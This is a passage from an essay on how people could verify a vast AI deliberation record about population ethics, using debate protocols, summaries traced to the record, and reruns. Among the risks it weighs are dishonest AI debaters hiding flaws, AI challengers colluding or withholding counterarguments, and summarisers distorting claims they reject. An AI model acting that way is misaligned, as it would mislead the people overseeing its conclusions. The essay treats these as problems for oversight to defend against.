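An honest challenger could probably find both problems in a six-step argument, but we can much less safely assume it would always find the error in 10 million passages.

The judge's accuracy matters most at step 3. A judge will uphold or reject that step depending on whether they find the total view's implication repugnant, so the debate would mostly return the opinion they already held. Irving and colleagues warn that people tend to judge arguments by whether they already believe the conclusion, and think it reasonable to doubt that debate would work for complex moral questions even if it works for simple factual ones. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out how a developer might use debate to argue that an AI research system is safe, but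 excludes questions that involve value judgments.

Because the judge reads so little, each ruling also matters more. If one disputed step decides the review and the judge is right 90% of the time, the review goes wrong 10% of the time even when the challenger has found the right passage. Adding more judges helps little if they share the moral intuition that misled the first. Experiments are needed to measure how accurately people judge debates in practice.

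Wrong verdicts can do further damage if people also use them to train the debaters. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies a model in which AI systems learn only from a judge's verdicts. It proves that in some tasks each wrong verdict can lead to many wrong answers, so a system's error rate may stay well above the judge's.

### When neither side can find the flaw

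Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, found a problem that better judges would not solve, called the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side can find. The honest debater may know from other evidence that the conclusion is false, but can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose prime factors nobody is known to have found. A quick test shows both debaters that the number is not prime, so it must have factors. The dishonest debater claims that it has none below some number X and none above X. At least one of these claims must be false, but an honest debater who could reliably tell which would be able to factor the number. If the honest debater objects that one of the claims is wrong without knowing which, the dishonest debater can make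 the same objection to the steps in the proof that the quick test works.

Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would defeat debate, because a judge could learn that factoring is unusually hard. They were more worried by physics puzzles, where they could build obfuscated arguments for every question they were studying. To build one, a debater supports a wrong answer with a claim that would probably be true if the answer were right, and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater then supports that claim in the same way. After many rounds, the debater either is defending something true or has collected enough false claims to make the wrong answer easy to defend. Honest arguments can also be long and depend on every step, so Barnes and Christiano saw no reliable way to tell them from obfuscated ones.

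Moral arguments could have the same structure. The agents might compare the two views on 1,000 test cases and claim that the critical-level view does at least as well on every one. Suppose it fails badly on one case, but showing this would take more work than either side can manage. A challenger with good independent reasons to doubt the conclusion still couldn't say which case was wrong.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust a debated argument only if a random search could have found its flaws. The argument must be either small or robust enough that it would take many flaws together to overturn it. This requirement removes much of the advantage debate was supposed to have over random sampling.

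### Protocols that do not require finding the flaw

An early response was to avoid breaking arguments into ever smaller parts. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes debates that an honest system can win with limited computing power. However, the debaters have to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge, and *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* notes that the written argument can be far too long to produce even when the AI's own reasoning is short.

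*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) instead gives the opponent an easier task. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each is true. Alice chooses one and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that claim until a person judges the last one. If Alice got the direction right, she earns more the further Bob's probability was from the truth.

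Suppose one of ten claims is false and neither side can tell which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice picks one, which is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If she hides the flaw among ten more claims in the next round, the error falls to about 0.01. Hiding the flaw gains her very little, because Bob never has to say where it is.

However, Bob can defeat some sound arguments by giving slightly low probabilities to many of their parts. An honest Alice is sure to win only if her argument is stable, meaning that if each part is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, for some small number ρ. If two thirds of studies support a drug, the claim that most studies support it has a ρ of 4, because a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn it. An argument that fails if any one of its 1,000 parts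 is wrong has a ρ of 1,000.

The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct. This avoids false conclusions but may leave people without an answer. The protection against a dishonest Alice also holds only on average over many questions, while people reviewing the example record have just one. An early version of the main theorem contained an error, which three of the paper's current authors found and fixed.

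*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes the earlier reliance on averages. Alice has to say which of her smaller claims are true. Bob wins immediately if he can show that her argument is too sensitive to a few errors. Otherwise he picks one of her claims at random, favoring those that matter more. He has to understand how the argument fits together, but he doesn't need to know which part is false.

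Suppose Alice says 66 of 99 papers support an assumption, and both sides agree that a majority is enough. If most papers do not support it, she must be wrong about at least 17 of her 66, so checking one of them at random finds an error about a quarter of the time. If she says only 50 support it, being wrong about one paper would overturn the result, and Bob can reject the argument as too sensitive.

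If each paper's support rests on a similar majority, and this pattern continues for three levels, a single run catches a false claim at least one time in 64. About 190 runs would catch it with 95% probability, while checking everything would take about 970,000 judgments. But if a conclusion needs every one of 10 million steps and one is wrong, Bob has a one-in-10-million chance of picking it, the same as a reader who picks a step at random. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol for this class of problems can do substantially better if it can obtain human judgments but cannot use knowledge of how people make them.

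If the agents' majority of 6,100 to 3,900 is wrong, at least 1,101 of the winning votes must be unfounded, so a winning vote picked at random would be unfounded about 18% of the time. But each vote rests on 1,000 passages. If a single bad passage can make a vote unfounded, the chance of picking a vote and then a passage that reveals the problem is about 1 in 5,500. A 95% chance of finding such a passage would take about 16,600 tries, no better than sampling the winning agents' passages at random.

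In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) question whether an opponent is necessary. They object that it may be unrealistic to assume, as debate does, two equally capable systems, one of them truthful. They prove that people can check a single AI system's work through targeted questions and spot checks, provided that a small share of wrong human judgments could not change the result. They also cite a proof that no efficient check of a single system works in general when the result depends on every judgment being right.

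These results weaken the mathematical case for preferring debate to random checks, but leave the practical case largely intact. An opponent is most useful when an argument is fragile and the opponent is good enough at moral philosophy to see where it fails. No set of rules can guarantee that skill, so people would have to test for it.

### Organising a review

People who want the conclusion accepted should not choose the challengers. In the example, philosophers who hold the total view might appoint some of them, and companies that compete with the agents' developer might supply others. Irving and colleagues warn that the two sides need to be roughly equal in strength, because a much stronger debater may be able to tell lies the weaker one can't refute. A copy of the same system is an equal match but is likely to have the same blind spots, so a review could use both copies and unrelated systems.

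The right incentives are also not obvious. *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (Teutsch and Reitwießner, 2017) addresses a similar problem in TrueBit, a system that pays strangers to carry out computations and lets others challenge the results. People paid simply for checking could take the money without looking carefully, and people paid only for finding errors would stop looking once errors became rare. TrueBit therefore makes about one result in a thousand wrong on purpose and offers a large reward for catching it.

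Reviewers could plant 10,000 flaws, one for every thousand passages, in the copies of the record that challengers read. Challengers would then always have something to find, and reviewers would learn which kinds of flaw challengers miss. The largest reward should go to the challenger who finds the most serious real flaw, because paying by the number of flaws would attract thousands of trivial complaints. To show that the conclusion depends on a flawed passage, a challenger would have to explain why the conclusion fails without it. The defender could answer with another argument for the same conclusion, which challengers could also attack.

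Challengers could also report omissions. If one says that no agent asked whether animals count as part of the population, the defender can refute this by pointing to a single passage where one did. This check works only for omissions that a challenger thinks of and is willing to mention, and even an honest debater can influence the outcome by choosing what to raise.

TrueBit discourages false alarms by making challengers put down a deposit, which they lose if the challenge is bogus. A larger reward justifies more speculative challenges: if it is nine times the deposit, a challenge is worth making whenever it has more than a 10% chance of success. Limiting the number of challenges would also help. If 20 challengers could bring up to 50 challenges each, and each challenge took 12 minutes to judge, the review would take at most 200 hours, as long as reading 3,000 random passages. In moral disputes,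 challengers should lose their deposits only for groundless complaints, not for serious objections on which reasonable judges disagree.

TrueBit assumes that its participants want to make as much money as possible and that its judges are always right. Neither assumption carries over easily to a moral review. An AI challenger might have reasons to keep quiet that no reward outweighs. Buhl and colleagues describe a similar risk in training, where a system may withhold good counterarguments that it does not want people to know about. They say nobody yet knows how to rule this out. One test they suggest is to keep one debater fixed and train its opponent further. If the fixed debater does hardly any worse, it probably wasn't holding much back.

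If no challenge succeeds, how much that should reassure people depends on how likely the challengers were to find and report a pivotal flaw. Suppose people think there is a 30% chance that the record contains such a flaw, and that no challenge ever succeeds against a record without one.

| Challengers | Chance that none reports a pivotal flaw if there is one | Chance of a pivotal flaw after no challenge succeeds |
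|---|---|---|
| One, which finds half of such flaws | 50% | 18% |
| Five, which each find half independently | 3% | 1% |
| Five, which all find the same half | 50% | 18% |
| Five, which have agreed to stay silent | 100% | 30% |

Five challengers are no better than one if they share the same blind spots, and they provide no evidence if they collude. Irving and colleagues note that rewarding both sides for appearing honest could encourage them to agree on the same lie, so the challengers' interests have to conflict with the defender's. Reviewers could also keep the challengers from communicating and give most of the reward to whoever reports a flaw first, so that each has a reason to break an agreement to stay silent. *A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit* (2018) proposes having several parties solve each task and comparing their answers, while still allowing outside challenges. Rewards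 for successful outside challengers fall exponentially, which discourages people from pooling and sharing results.

Planted flaws help detect collusion only if the challengers can't tell them from real ones. A colluding group that recognised the planted flaws could report all of them and stay silent about a real flaw that mattered.

Challengers also need a definite argument to attack. In the theorem, both sides and the judge know how every gate connects to the others, but a record of 10 billion words of notes, messages and abandoned drafts doesn't show how its parts connect. If the defender can answer every objection by saying that the conclusion rests on some other passage, a failed challenge shows very little. Before the review begins, the defender should therefore have to state the main argument and identify the passages that support each part of it.

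## The case for reading a summary traced to the record

A statement of the main argument, with each part linked to the passages that support it, already summarizes the record. If AI systems can write one that people can check, most people who have to rely on the conclusion may not need to read much else.

People in government already rely on summaries, such as briefings for ministers and clerks' memos for judges. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, publishes reports that can run to thousands of pages, each with a much shorter summary for policymakers. Findings in the summary cite the relevant sections of the full report, so a sceptical official can look up the evidence.

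In the example, a 10,000-word summary would take 40 minutes to read. If it contained 500 claims, each linked to the most important passage behind it, one person could follow every link in about 33 hours, or check 50 randomly chosen claims in an afternoon. The summary would also show readers how the argument fits together. Someone who has read 3,000 random passages knows roughly how often the agents made mistakes, but may still not know why they favoured the critical-level view.

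In an early version of this idea, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained the language model GPT-3 to summarise novels in stages (*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, 2021). A reader who doubted a single fact in the final summary could trace it through the intermediate summaries to the original text. People could also judge any summary without having read the book, by comparing it with the short text it was based on.

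### Three ways to summarise a very long text

Wu and colleagues' method is now called hierarchical merging. A model summarises each passage separately, then summarises groups of those summaries, and continues until the text is short enough. If every level shortens the text tenfold, a 1,000-word passage becomes a 100-word summary, and ten of these summaries become one new 100-word summary. Reducing 10 billion words to 10,000, a factor of a million, takes six levels. The final text consists of 100 summaries that each cover 100,000 passages. The top two levels contain 1,100 summaries, and one person could check them all in about 80 hours by comparing each with the 1,000 words it summarises.

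The model can misread a passage because it summarises each one without knowing the rest. In a scene from *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the main character for her hand in a dance, but Wu and colleagues' model reported a marriage proposal. In the example record, a model could mistake an agent's description of the total view for an endorsement, because the agent rejects the view only in the next passage.

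In incremental updating, a model reads the text in order and keeps one running summary, which it revises after each piece and condenses when it gets too long. The model therefore reads each piece along with a summary of what came before. But a point from the beginning is lost if any later revision drops it. If the model reads 750,000 words at a time (about a million tokens), the example record takes about 13,300 revisions. Even if each revision has a 99.99% chance of keeping an early point, the point has only a 26% chance of reaching the final summary.

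*BooookScore* (Chang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared the two methods on 100 recently published books. GPT-4 summarised each book both ways, and four experienced proofreaders were paid to mark anything confusing. They marked 840 problems in the summaries made by updating and 353 in those made by merging, but updating kept more detail. The study measured only whether the summaries made sense on their own, because the books were too long for the researchers to check the summaries against them.

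The third method is a single pass, in which the model reads the whole text at once. *Evaluating Character Understanding of Large Language Models via Character Profiling* (2024) added this option once some models could read an entire book. *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization* (Wan, Vig and colleagues, 2024) found that, for texts GPT-4o could read in one pass, merging and updating both gave less faithful summaries than asking for a summary directly.

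No current model can take in 10 billion words, so a single pass could replace only the lowest levels of merging, and perhaps not many of those. Hamilton, Hicke and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long, Didn't Model*, asked seven leading models to summarise the plots of novels, describe their settings and say how much time passes in the story. None of the models kept a stable understanding beyond 64,000 tokens, which is about 48 passages of the example record. Reading more text at once reduces the number of levels, but it can make each level less reliable.

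### What six levels of merging lose

Suppose that a model keeps an important point with the same probability at every level, and that the levels are independent.

| Chance of surviving one level | Chance of surviving three levels | Chance of surviving six levels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 97% | 94% |
| 0.97 | 91% | 83% |
| 0.90 | 73% | 53% |
| 0.80 | 51% | 26% |

A model that keeps 97% of important points at each level of summary would lose about one in six by the final summary. A model that keeps 90% would lose nearly half. These figures apply only to points that the model identifies as important. The final summary has one word for every million in the record, so a point that looks ordinary has almost no chance of being included.

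Later levels cannot recover the lost information if they are written only from the summaries below them. *ConCise* (2026) explains this with the data processing inequality, a result from information theory which implies that rewriting a summary cannot add information about the source. It proposes leaving each partial result unchanged and adding new ones after it. This stops the repeated loss, but the text grows with every addition.

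Merging also favours points that agents repeat. If each mention has a 90% chance of surviving each level, a point that appears in three separate parts of the record has about a 90% chance of reaching the top, compared with 53% for a point that appears once. The summary will therefore almost certainly include an argument that thousands of agents repeated, but it might omit a decisive objection that only one agent raised.

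A crucial flaw may look trivial where it first occurs. Wu and colleagues give the example of mystery novels, where an early detail may matter only much later, and say that a theme can disappear if each hint of it is too small to include in a chapter summary. In the example record, an early passage might confuse "not worse" with "better". A summary of that passage would probably drop the exact wording, so the final summary would contain only what later passages concluded from it.

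Misstatements also build up from one level of summary to the next. People rated Wu and colleagues' whole-book summaries much lower than the individual stages, because the final summary inherited errors from every level. According to *SPD-RAG* (2026), Ou and Lapata found in 2025 that merging can amplify statements with no basis in the source, and proposed replacing intermediate summaries with relevant source passages. Those passages should help a model correct a distorted point, but they probably help less with a point that an earlier level dropped, because the model may have no cue to look for it.

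### How a faithful summary can mislead

A summary is faithful if the source supports every claim in it. Coverage is the share of the source's important content that the summary retains. Suppose the final summary of the example record includes this paragraph, with a link for each sentence:

"Of the 10,000 agents, 6,100 favoured the critical-level view. They argued that it avoids ranking 2 trillion lives barely worth living above 10 billion excellent ones. The agents also replied to the main objections."

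All three sentences could be true. But suppose 1,500 of the 6,100 agents accepted the critical-level view only with a threshold below 1, while the conclusion uses a threshold of 2. Then only 4,600 agents supported the conclusion, fewer than half of all the agents. Suppose also that some agents objected that the view implies it is better to create one miserable person than 100 people whose lives are worth living, and that most agents who read the reply found it weak. A reader who checked every link would find no error, but would wrongly believe that a majority supported the conclusion and had dealt with the objections.

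This can happen without anyone intending it if a model keeps "favoured the critical-level view" but drops "if the threshold is below 1" at just one of the six levels.

### How faithful AI summaries are

Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) hired 14 readers for *FABLES*, the first large study of faithfulness in book-length summaries. Each reader had already read at least one of the study's 26 new novels for pleasure. Five models summarised each book by hierarchical merging, and the readers judged 3,158 claims from the summaries. They rated about 90% of the claims from Claude 3 Opus as faithful, 78% from GPT-4 and about 70% from the weakest model. The readers also complained that summaries left out important events and themes, and even the two strongest models gave too much weight to the ends of books.

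*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on five collections of texts. Three people rated each summary without knowing who or what had written it. They ranked the human summary above the model's in 66% to 90% of comparisons, depending on the model. Human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher for faithfulness and informativeness on a five-point scale, but those by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were more coherent. A reader who judges a summary by how well it reads could therefore trust it too much.

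No person could summarize 10 billion words, so this comparison mainly shows that the models still had room to improve. Stronger models have come out since and may have lower error rates.

More capable models are not always more faithful. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) wrote 940 pairs of short documents that were identical except for their central claim, which the model would accept in one document and reject in the other. All 22 model versions tested were less faithful when summarising claims they would reject, and within model families the gap was usually larger for larger models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 faithfully summarised about 99% of the documents with claims it would accept, but only 67% of the others.

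The kind of failure matters as much as the rate. On safety-related documents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly failed by refusing to write a summary, which a reader would notice. One version of Tulu 3 wrote summaries that reversed the original claim without warning for 47% of the safety-related documents it would disagree with.

Models did better on moral and political claims. When Zahraei and colleagues asked only for a summary, every model was faithful to at least 86.6% of the documents on historical, moral, political and unsettled scientific questions, probably because the models had no firm beliefs about those questions. But when they asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to reason first, it was faithful to only about 31%, often because it described the source as fiction, satire or a thought experiment. Readers might not notice this distortion in a record on population ethics, which is full of real thought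 experiments.

### Where errors collect

Faithfulness can also depend on where the information appears in the source. Wan and colleagues studied summaries of six collections of long texts. They compared each summary sentence with the part of the source that best supported it, so omissions did not lower a summary's score. In most collections, models were more faithful to the beginning and end than to the middle. In one collection with about 100 documents per summary, GPT-4o's faithfulness score was 85% when the most important documents came last and 63% when they came first.

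People could test for this by having a model summarise the same group of passages in several orders. If the summary changes, they should read the passages themselves. The test suits collections of separate arguments better than one long argument, because a chain of reasoning loses its meaning when shuffled.

Errors can also collect near the end of the summary itself. In *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) had four small models write long summaries, divided each summary into fifths and scored each fifth for faithfulness. With an input of 8,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.76 in the first fifth and 0.61 in the last. Mistral 7B also dropped at that length, from 0.87 to 0.81, but did not decline at most other input lengths. In a test where Llama summarised pieces of the text and merged the results, its score for the last fifth rose from 0.64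 to 0.75.

Wan and colleagues found that merging reduced faithfulness, but Yang and colleagues asked for much longer summaries. The best method may therefore depend on the length of the output, and the example needs 10,000 words. Anyone checking the output's claims should check some from every part, especially if the conclusion comes last.

### Whether automatic checks can replace readers

Automatic measures of faithfulness could check far more claims than people can, but they work poorly on long texts. Kim and colleagues tried several ways of using AI to check claims about seven of the books in their study. The best method gave Claude 3 Opus the entire book and one claim at a time. It scored only 58.2 out of 100 for finding unfaithful claims on F1, a measure that falls when a checker misses unfaithful claims or flags faithful ones.

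Other automatic measures have similar problems. Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, changed the wording of summaries in seven ways that should not affect their faithfulness, such as paraphrasing them or replacing a statement with an equivalent negative one. They then ran six widely used measures on summaries of stories, legal judgments and scientific papers. The scores from all six changed to some degree, although MiniCheck's changed very little except on negative statements.

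The measures were also less reliable for claims that resembled many parts of the source. If the record were a million times longer than the final summary, most claims in the summary would be of this kind. Automatic checks could still help people decide which claims to read first, but a high score alone would not justify accepting a summary.

### Whether summaries keep the arguments

The reasoning is the most important part of a deliberation record. In *ARC*, Elaraby and Litman (2025) tested how much of the reasoning eight small open models keep when they summarize 1,049 Canadian legal opinions and 40 scientific articles. They broke the important arguments in each text into individual facts and used another model to judge whether the summary included each fact, omitted it or got it wrong. Summaries omitted between 28% and 56% of the facts, depending on the model, the collection and the judge,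 but misstated fewer than 6%.

If larger models behave similarly, checking only for faithfulness would miss most of a summary's flaws. The larger models in the study generally did better, so the omission rates may not apply to today's best systems.

On scientific articles, the best model covered about 80% of the important facts, compared with 84% for human summaries. The models did worse on legal opinions, where arguments made up less than 8% of the text. They also kept the court's conclusions better than its reasons or the issues it had to decide. A deliberation record, with its many drafts, notes and messages, may be more like the legal opinions. A summary of the example record with the same tendency would include the verdict but omit much of what people need to judge it.

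### AI summaries of public deliberations

The closest test involves large public consultations, where officials need a short account of what thousands of people think. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) introduced DeliberationBank, a collection of 3,000 opinions from people in the United States on ten questions about technology and public policy. Another 4,500 people gave their own opinions and rated AI summaries on how well they represented those opinions, how informative and neutral they were, and how suitable they were for making policy. The researchers trained a small model on these ratings and used it to score summaries by 18 language models.

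To test how well summaries represented minority opinions, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes people's lives, and asked participants whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans. On a scale from 0 to 1, summaries represented self-described minorities less well by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. When the researchers picked groups at random instead, the difference was 0.001 to 0.002. The gap of 0.08 is substantial, since the overall scores of the best and worst of the 18 models differed by 0.07.

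The researchers also used software to find opinions with unusual content, including unusual reasons for a common position. One person, for example, supported tariffs because they might restart conversations about race. Most of these opinions did not come from people who saw themselves as a minority, but summaries also represented them less well, by an average of 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. This second result may be more worrying for moral deliberation, because a new argument usually starts out as an unusual one.

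Minority positions therefore seem to survive in weakened form. The evidence is limited because the scoring model's scores correlated only moderately with people's (about 0.48), and the participants wrote short opinions rather than long arguments. The summaries also weren't merged repeatedly, as they are in the example, where a small loss for minority arguments at each of six levels could add up to a large one.

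### Links, rival summaries and samples from the source

Links make a summary easier to check, but a working link to a relevant page does not show that a claim is true. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) examined research reports that 14 language models wrote with linked sources. The links usually worked and led to relevant pages, but factual accuracy, or whether the page supported the claim, was the weakest of the three qualities for every provider. It also fell as the models searched more deeply.

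Some claims also need more support than any short list of passages can give. Readers in Kim and colleagues' study said the right citation for a claim about a book's style or themes would sometimes be the entire book. AI checkers did worse when they saw only the quotations readers had chosen as evidence than when they saw the whole book. In the example, one link can support "agent 412 rejected the total view", but not "the agents treated the total view fairly". Whoever writes the summary should have to explain how they reached broad claims like the second, and people could test those claims on a random sample of relevant passages.

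Even if every link is correct, people who follow the links from a summary can check only its faithfulness to the passages it cites. If each of 500 claims cited five different passages, the links would lead to 2,500 passages, or 0.025% of the record. An objection in one of the other 9,997,500 passages could overturn the conclusion without making any cited claim false. To test coverage, people have to start from the record and check whether its important points appear in the summary.

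Having several systems write separate summaries would help people find omissions. If one summary includes an objection that the others omit, people can check the record for it. Agreement between the summaries is weaker evidence that they are complete, because the systems may leave out the same things. Liu and colleagues found that different model families write in similar ways.

Dissenters have a stronger reason to look for what the main summary leaves out. Courts let judges who disagree with a ruling publish their own opinions, and the 3,900 agents who opposed the critical-level view could publish their own summary. It would probably mention the 1,500 conditional votes, and it would take another 40 minutes to read. The dissenters might be just as selective as the majority, so people would need to check their links too. Neither side has much reason to report a point that hurts both, and both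 summaries might also leave out agents who voted with the majority for unusual reasons.

Reviewers could also read a selection of the agents' own statements. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) compares ways to choose a small set of participants' statements that represents everyone. Under a weak rule, seven statements may count as fair representation if two of them are popular, whatever the other five say. A stricter rule requires each chosen statement to represent about the same number of participants. With ten statements for 10,000 agents, each would represent about 1,000 of them, so the dissenters would get about four. Using the agents' own statements avoids distortion by a summariser, but several statements might make the same point, and an argument that only one agent made would still have little chance of selection.

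The most direct way to test a summary's coverage is to sample facts from the source and check whether the summary includes them. In *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs*, Deng, Lee and colleagues (2025) divided 16 novels into short sections and had GPT-4o extract more than 22,000 key facts at three levels: central themes, supporting ideas and fine details. They then gave eight models a whole novel, asked for summaries answering questions about particular sections, and counted how many of the key facts appeared. The models had the most trouble with fine details. Automated judgments agreed with experts' more than 90% of the time, so this kind of test could cover much more text than people could read.

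A random passage from the example record would usually contain nothing that belongs in a 10,000-word summary. A random sample of 100 dissenting agents' final statements would be more useful. People would write down each agent's main reason before seeing the summary, then check whether the summary included it. If the summary omitted a reason that one in 20 dissenters gave, the sample would include that reason more than 99% of the time. People would need a different test for arguments that only one or two agents made.

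### Measuring what reaches the top

None of these studies measures how often a decisive point survives six levels of summarising. Reviewers could measure this by writing 1,000 considerations that a panel of philosophers agrees would overturn or seriously weaken a conclusion, and adding them one at a time to copies of a record before a model summarises it. They would vary whether a point appeared in one passage or hundreds, whether it came early or late, and whether it came from the majority or from dissenters.

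With hierarchical merging, this would take fairly little computation. Changing one passage affects only one summary at each level, so 1,000 points that each appear in a single passage would require 6,000 new summaries. Reviewers could check whether each point was still present and correct at every level. About 830 points should reach the top if models keep 97% of them at each level, but only about 530 if models keep 90%. As with the flaws planted for challengers, the summarising model must not be able to recognise these points.

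A summary can also keep a point but distort it. *Rate-distortion Assessment for Hierarchical Content Summarization* (2026) proposes writing questions from the source, from general to specific, and treating two texts as equivalent if they lead to consistent answers. In the example, reviewers could ask which threshold the supporters of the critical-level view accepted. A summary that left out the 1,500 agents' condition would lead to the wrong answer, even if every claim in it was true.

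The last part of the test would compare the judgments of two groups. One would read a record of 500,000 words, which takes about 33 hours, and the other would read only its traced summary. Both would then judge how well the record supported its conclusion. People could rely on a traced summary for most of what they need to know about a record's contents if the groups usually agreed, including on records with a planted decisive point, and if nearly all such points survived six levels in the larger test. If only about half the points survived, people should use the summary mainly to decide what to read next.

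## The case for rerunning the deliberation and comparing results

People who doubt a deliberation could rerun it. In the example, they would put the question about happy people to another 10,000 agents, without showing them the first results, and see whether the new agents also favour the critical-level view.

Scientists repeat experiments for a similar reason. An accident that spoils a result in one laboratory is unlikely to happen the same way in another, so a result that several laboratories obtain is probably not due to an accident.

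Reruns also have practical advantages over reading the record. Nobody has to find a pivotal flaw, because a new group of agents probably wouldn't make the same mistake at the same point. People can compare five short verdicts in an hour, however long the records behind them are. A rerun can also reveal an omission, which no passage of the first record shows. If the agents in each run have a 40% chance of asking whether animals count as part of the population, the chance that none of them ask in five independent runs is 0.6^5, or about 8%.

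### Why separate deliberations might converge on the truth

In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog argues that AI systems trained in different ways should converge if they are finding the truth. If they agree on only some subjects, people could trust them on those. Systems that reason very differently should have different weaknesses, so it would be a strange coincidence if they all reached the same false view.

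The argument works only if the systems have some ability to recognise moral truth. Bentham's Bulldog points out that people seem to know many things they can't check directly, for example, that stars beyond the visible universe still exist. Evolution selected people for reproduction rather than philosophy, but they gained some philosophical knowledge anyway because they could reason. Developers could aim for philosophical skill much more directly.

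In an "escalating ladder", human philosophers grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, not on whether they reach the answers the philosophers prefer. Developers use the grades to improve the systems, the improved systems grade the next generation, and so on. This works as long as graders can recognise better philosophy than they can produce. Developers could build several ladders and compare the systems at the top. But if every ladder starts with the same philosophers, the systems may agree because of those philosophers' tastes.

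Bentham's Bulldog considers a plan by the researcher Carl Shulman arguably the most promising. Developers would train several superintelligent systems with different "epistemic constitutions", or broad approaches to reasoning. One system might give great weight to intuitions about particular cases, and another to simple general principles. People would test the systems on questions whose answers they can check, in mathematics, physical science and forecasting. They would then ask the best-performing systems the moral questions, and perhaps combine several systems' answers so that one system's quirks did not determine the result.

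Shulman's plan in effect treats a system's accuracy in subjects with checkable answers as a guide to its moral reasoning. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that this might fail, either because moral questions call for a different kind of reasoning or because good reasoning reaches the right moral view only if it starts from the right intuitions. Suppose one system prefers simple theories and adopts the total view, while another gives more weight to particular cases and adopts the critical-level view. Both could forecast elections equally well, because forecasting an election doesn't depend on whether a life with a welfare of 1 is worth adding. Bentham's Bulldog replies that training for general accuracy might improve a system's intuitions too, for example by removing the human tendency to neglect a problem's scale.

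The tests could also make the chosen systems more alike. If systems that prefer simple theories do better on the checkable questions, the chosen systems may all share that preference, and their agreement on a moral question would partly reflect how people selected them.

### How much agreement is worth

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the classic theorem about majority votes in 1785. It applies when a group votes on a question with two possible answers, one of which is right, and each voter independently has the same chance, above one half, of being right. As the group grows, the majority becomes more reliable, and its chance of being right approaches 100%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares such votes to repeated tosses of a coin biased towards the truth. If each voter is right 70% of the time, the majority in a group of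 five is right about 84% of the time, and in a group of 11 about 92%.

Unanimous agreement is stronger evidence than a bare majority. Suppose people consider the total view and the critical-level view equally likely before any run, and each run has a 70% chance of choosing the right one. If the critical-level view is right, five independent runs all choose it with probability 0.7^5, or about 16.8%. If it is wrong, they all choose it with probability 0.3^5, or about 0.24%. Their agreement is about 69 times as likely if the view is right, which raises people's confidence in it from 50% to 98.6%.

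Now suppose there is a 50% chance that all the runs share a disposition, perhaps a habit of reasoning acquired from the same training text, that makes them always give the same answer. That answer is still right 70% of the time. The chance that all five runs agree on the right answer is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.7^5, or 43.4%, and the chance that they agree on the wrong one is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.3^5, or 15.1%. Agreement now raises people's confidence only to 74%.

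| Runs, all giving the same answer | Confidence if the runs are independent | Confidence if there was a 50% chance of a shared disposition | Chance of a shared disposition, given the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 50% |
| 2 | 84.5% | 75.3% | 63% |
| 3 | 92.7% | 76.1% | 73% |
| 5 | 98.6% | 74.2% | 85% |
| 10 | 99.98% | 70.8% | 97% |

If the runs might share a disposition, unanimous agreement is most convincing at three runs and becomes less convincing after that. Ten independent runs that are each right 70% of the time would all agree only about 3% of the time, so when ten runs agree, people should suspect a common cause. If that cause is a shared disposition, the other nine runs add no evidence to the first.

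A little disagreement can therefore be reassuring. If four of five runs choose the critical-level view and one doesn't, the runs can't share a disposition of this kind, and confidence in the majority's answer is 92.7%, much higher than after a unanimous result. Real dispositions would push runs towards an answer without forcing it on all of them, so one dissenting run would weaken the suspicion of a shared disposition but not remove it.

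Statisticians summarise this loss of information as an effective number of runs, n/(1 + (n − 1)r), where r is the average correlation between whether one run is right and whether another is. It ranges from 0 for independent runs to 1 for runs that are always right or wrong together. In the model above, two runs are both right 59.5% of the time, halfway between 49% for independent runs and 70% for identical ones, so r is 0.5. Five runs then count as about 1.7 independent runs, and a million as slightly fewer than two. The formula describes how precisely the runs' average result measures their accuracy, but not how confident people should be after a unanimous result, which also depends on why the runs are correlated.

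The formula also applies to the 10,000 agents who wrote the example record. Even if r were 0.1, their votes would carry about as much information as ten independent ones. The agents also read one another's messages, which probably makes r higher.

### Causes that separate runs share

Keeping runs apart doesn't make them independent. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, describe a trial in which sunny weather makes every juror see more good in the defendant. The jurors never speak to one another, but if one votes to acquit, the others are more likely to as well. Reruns have many such common causes, including the models' training text, the wording of the question and the reading material.

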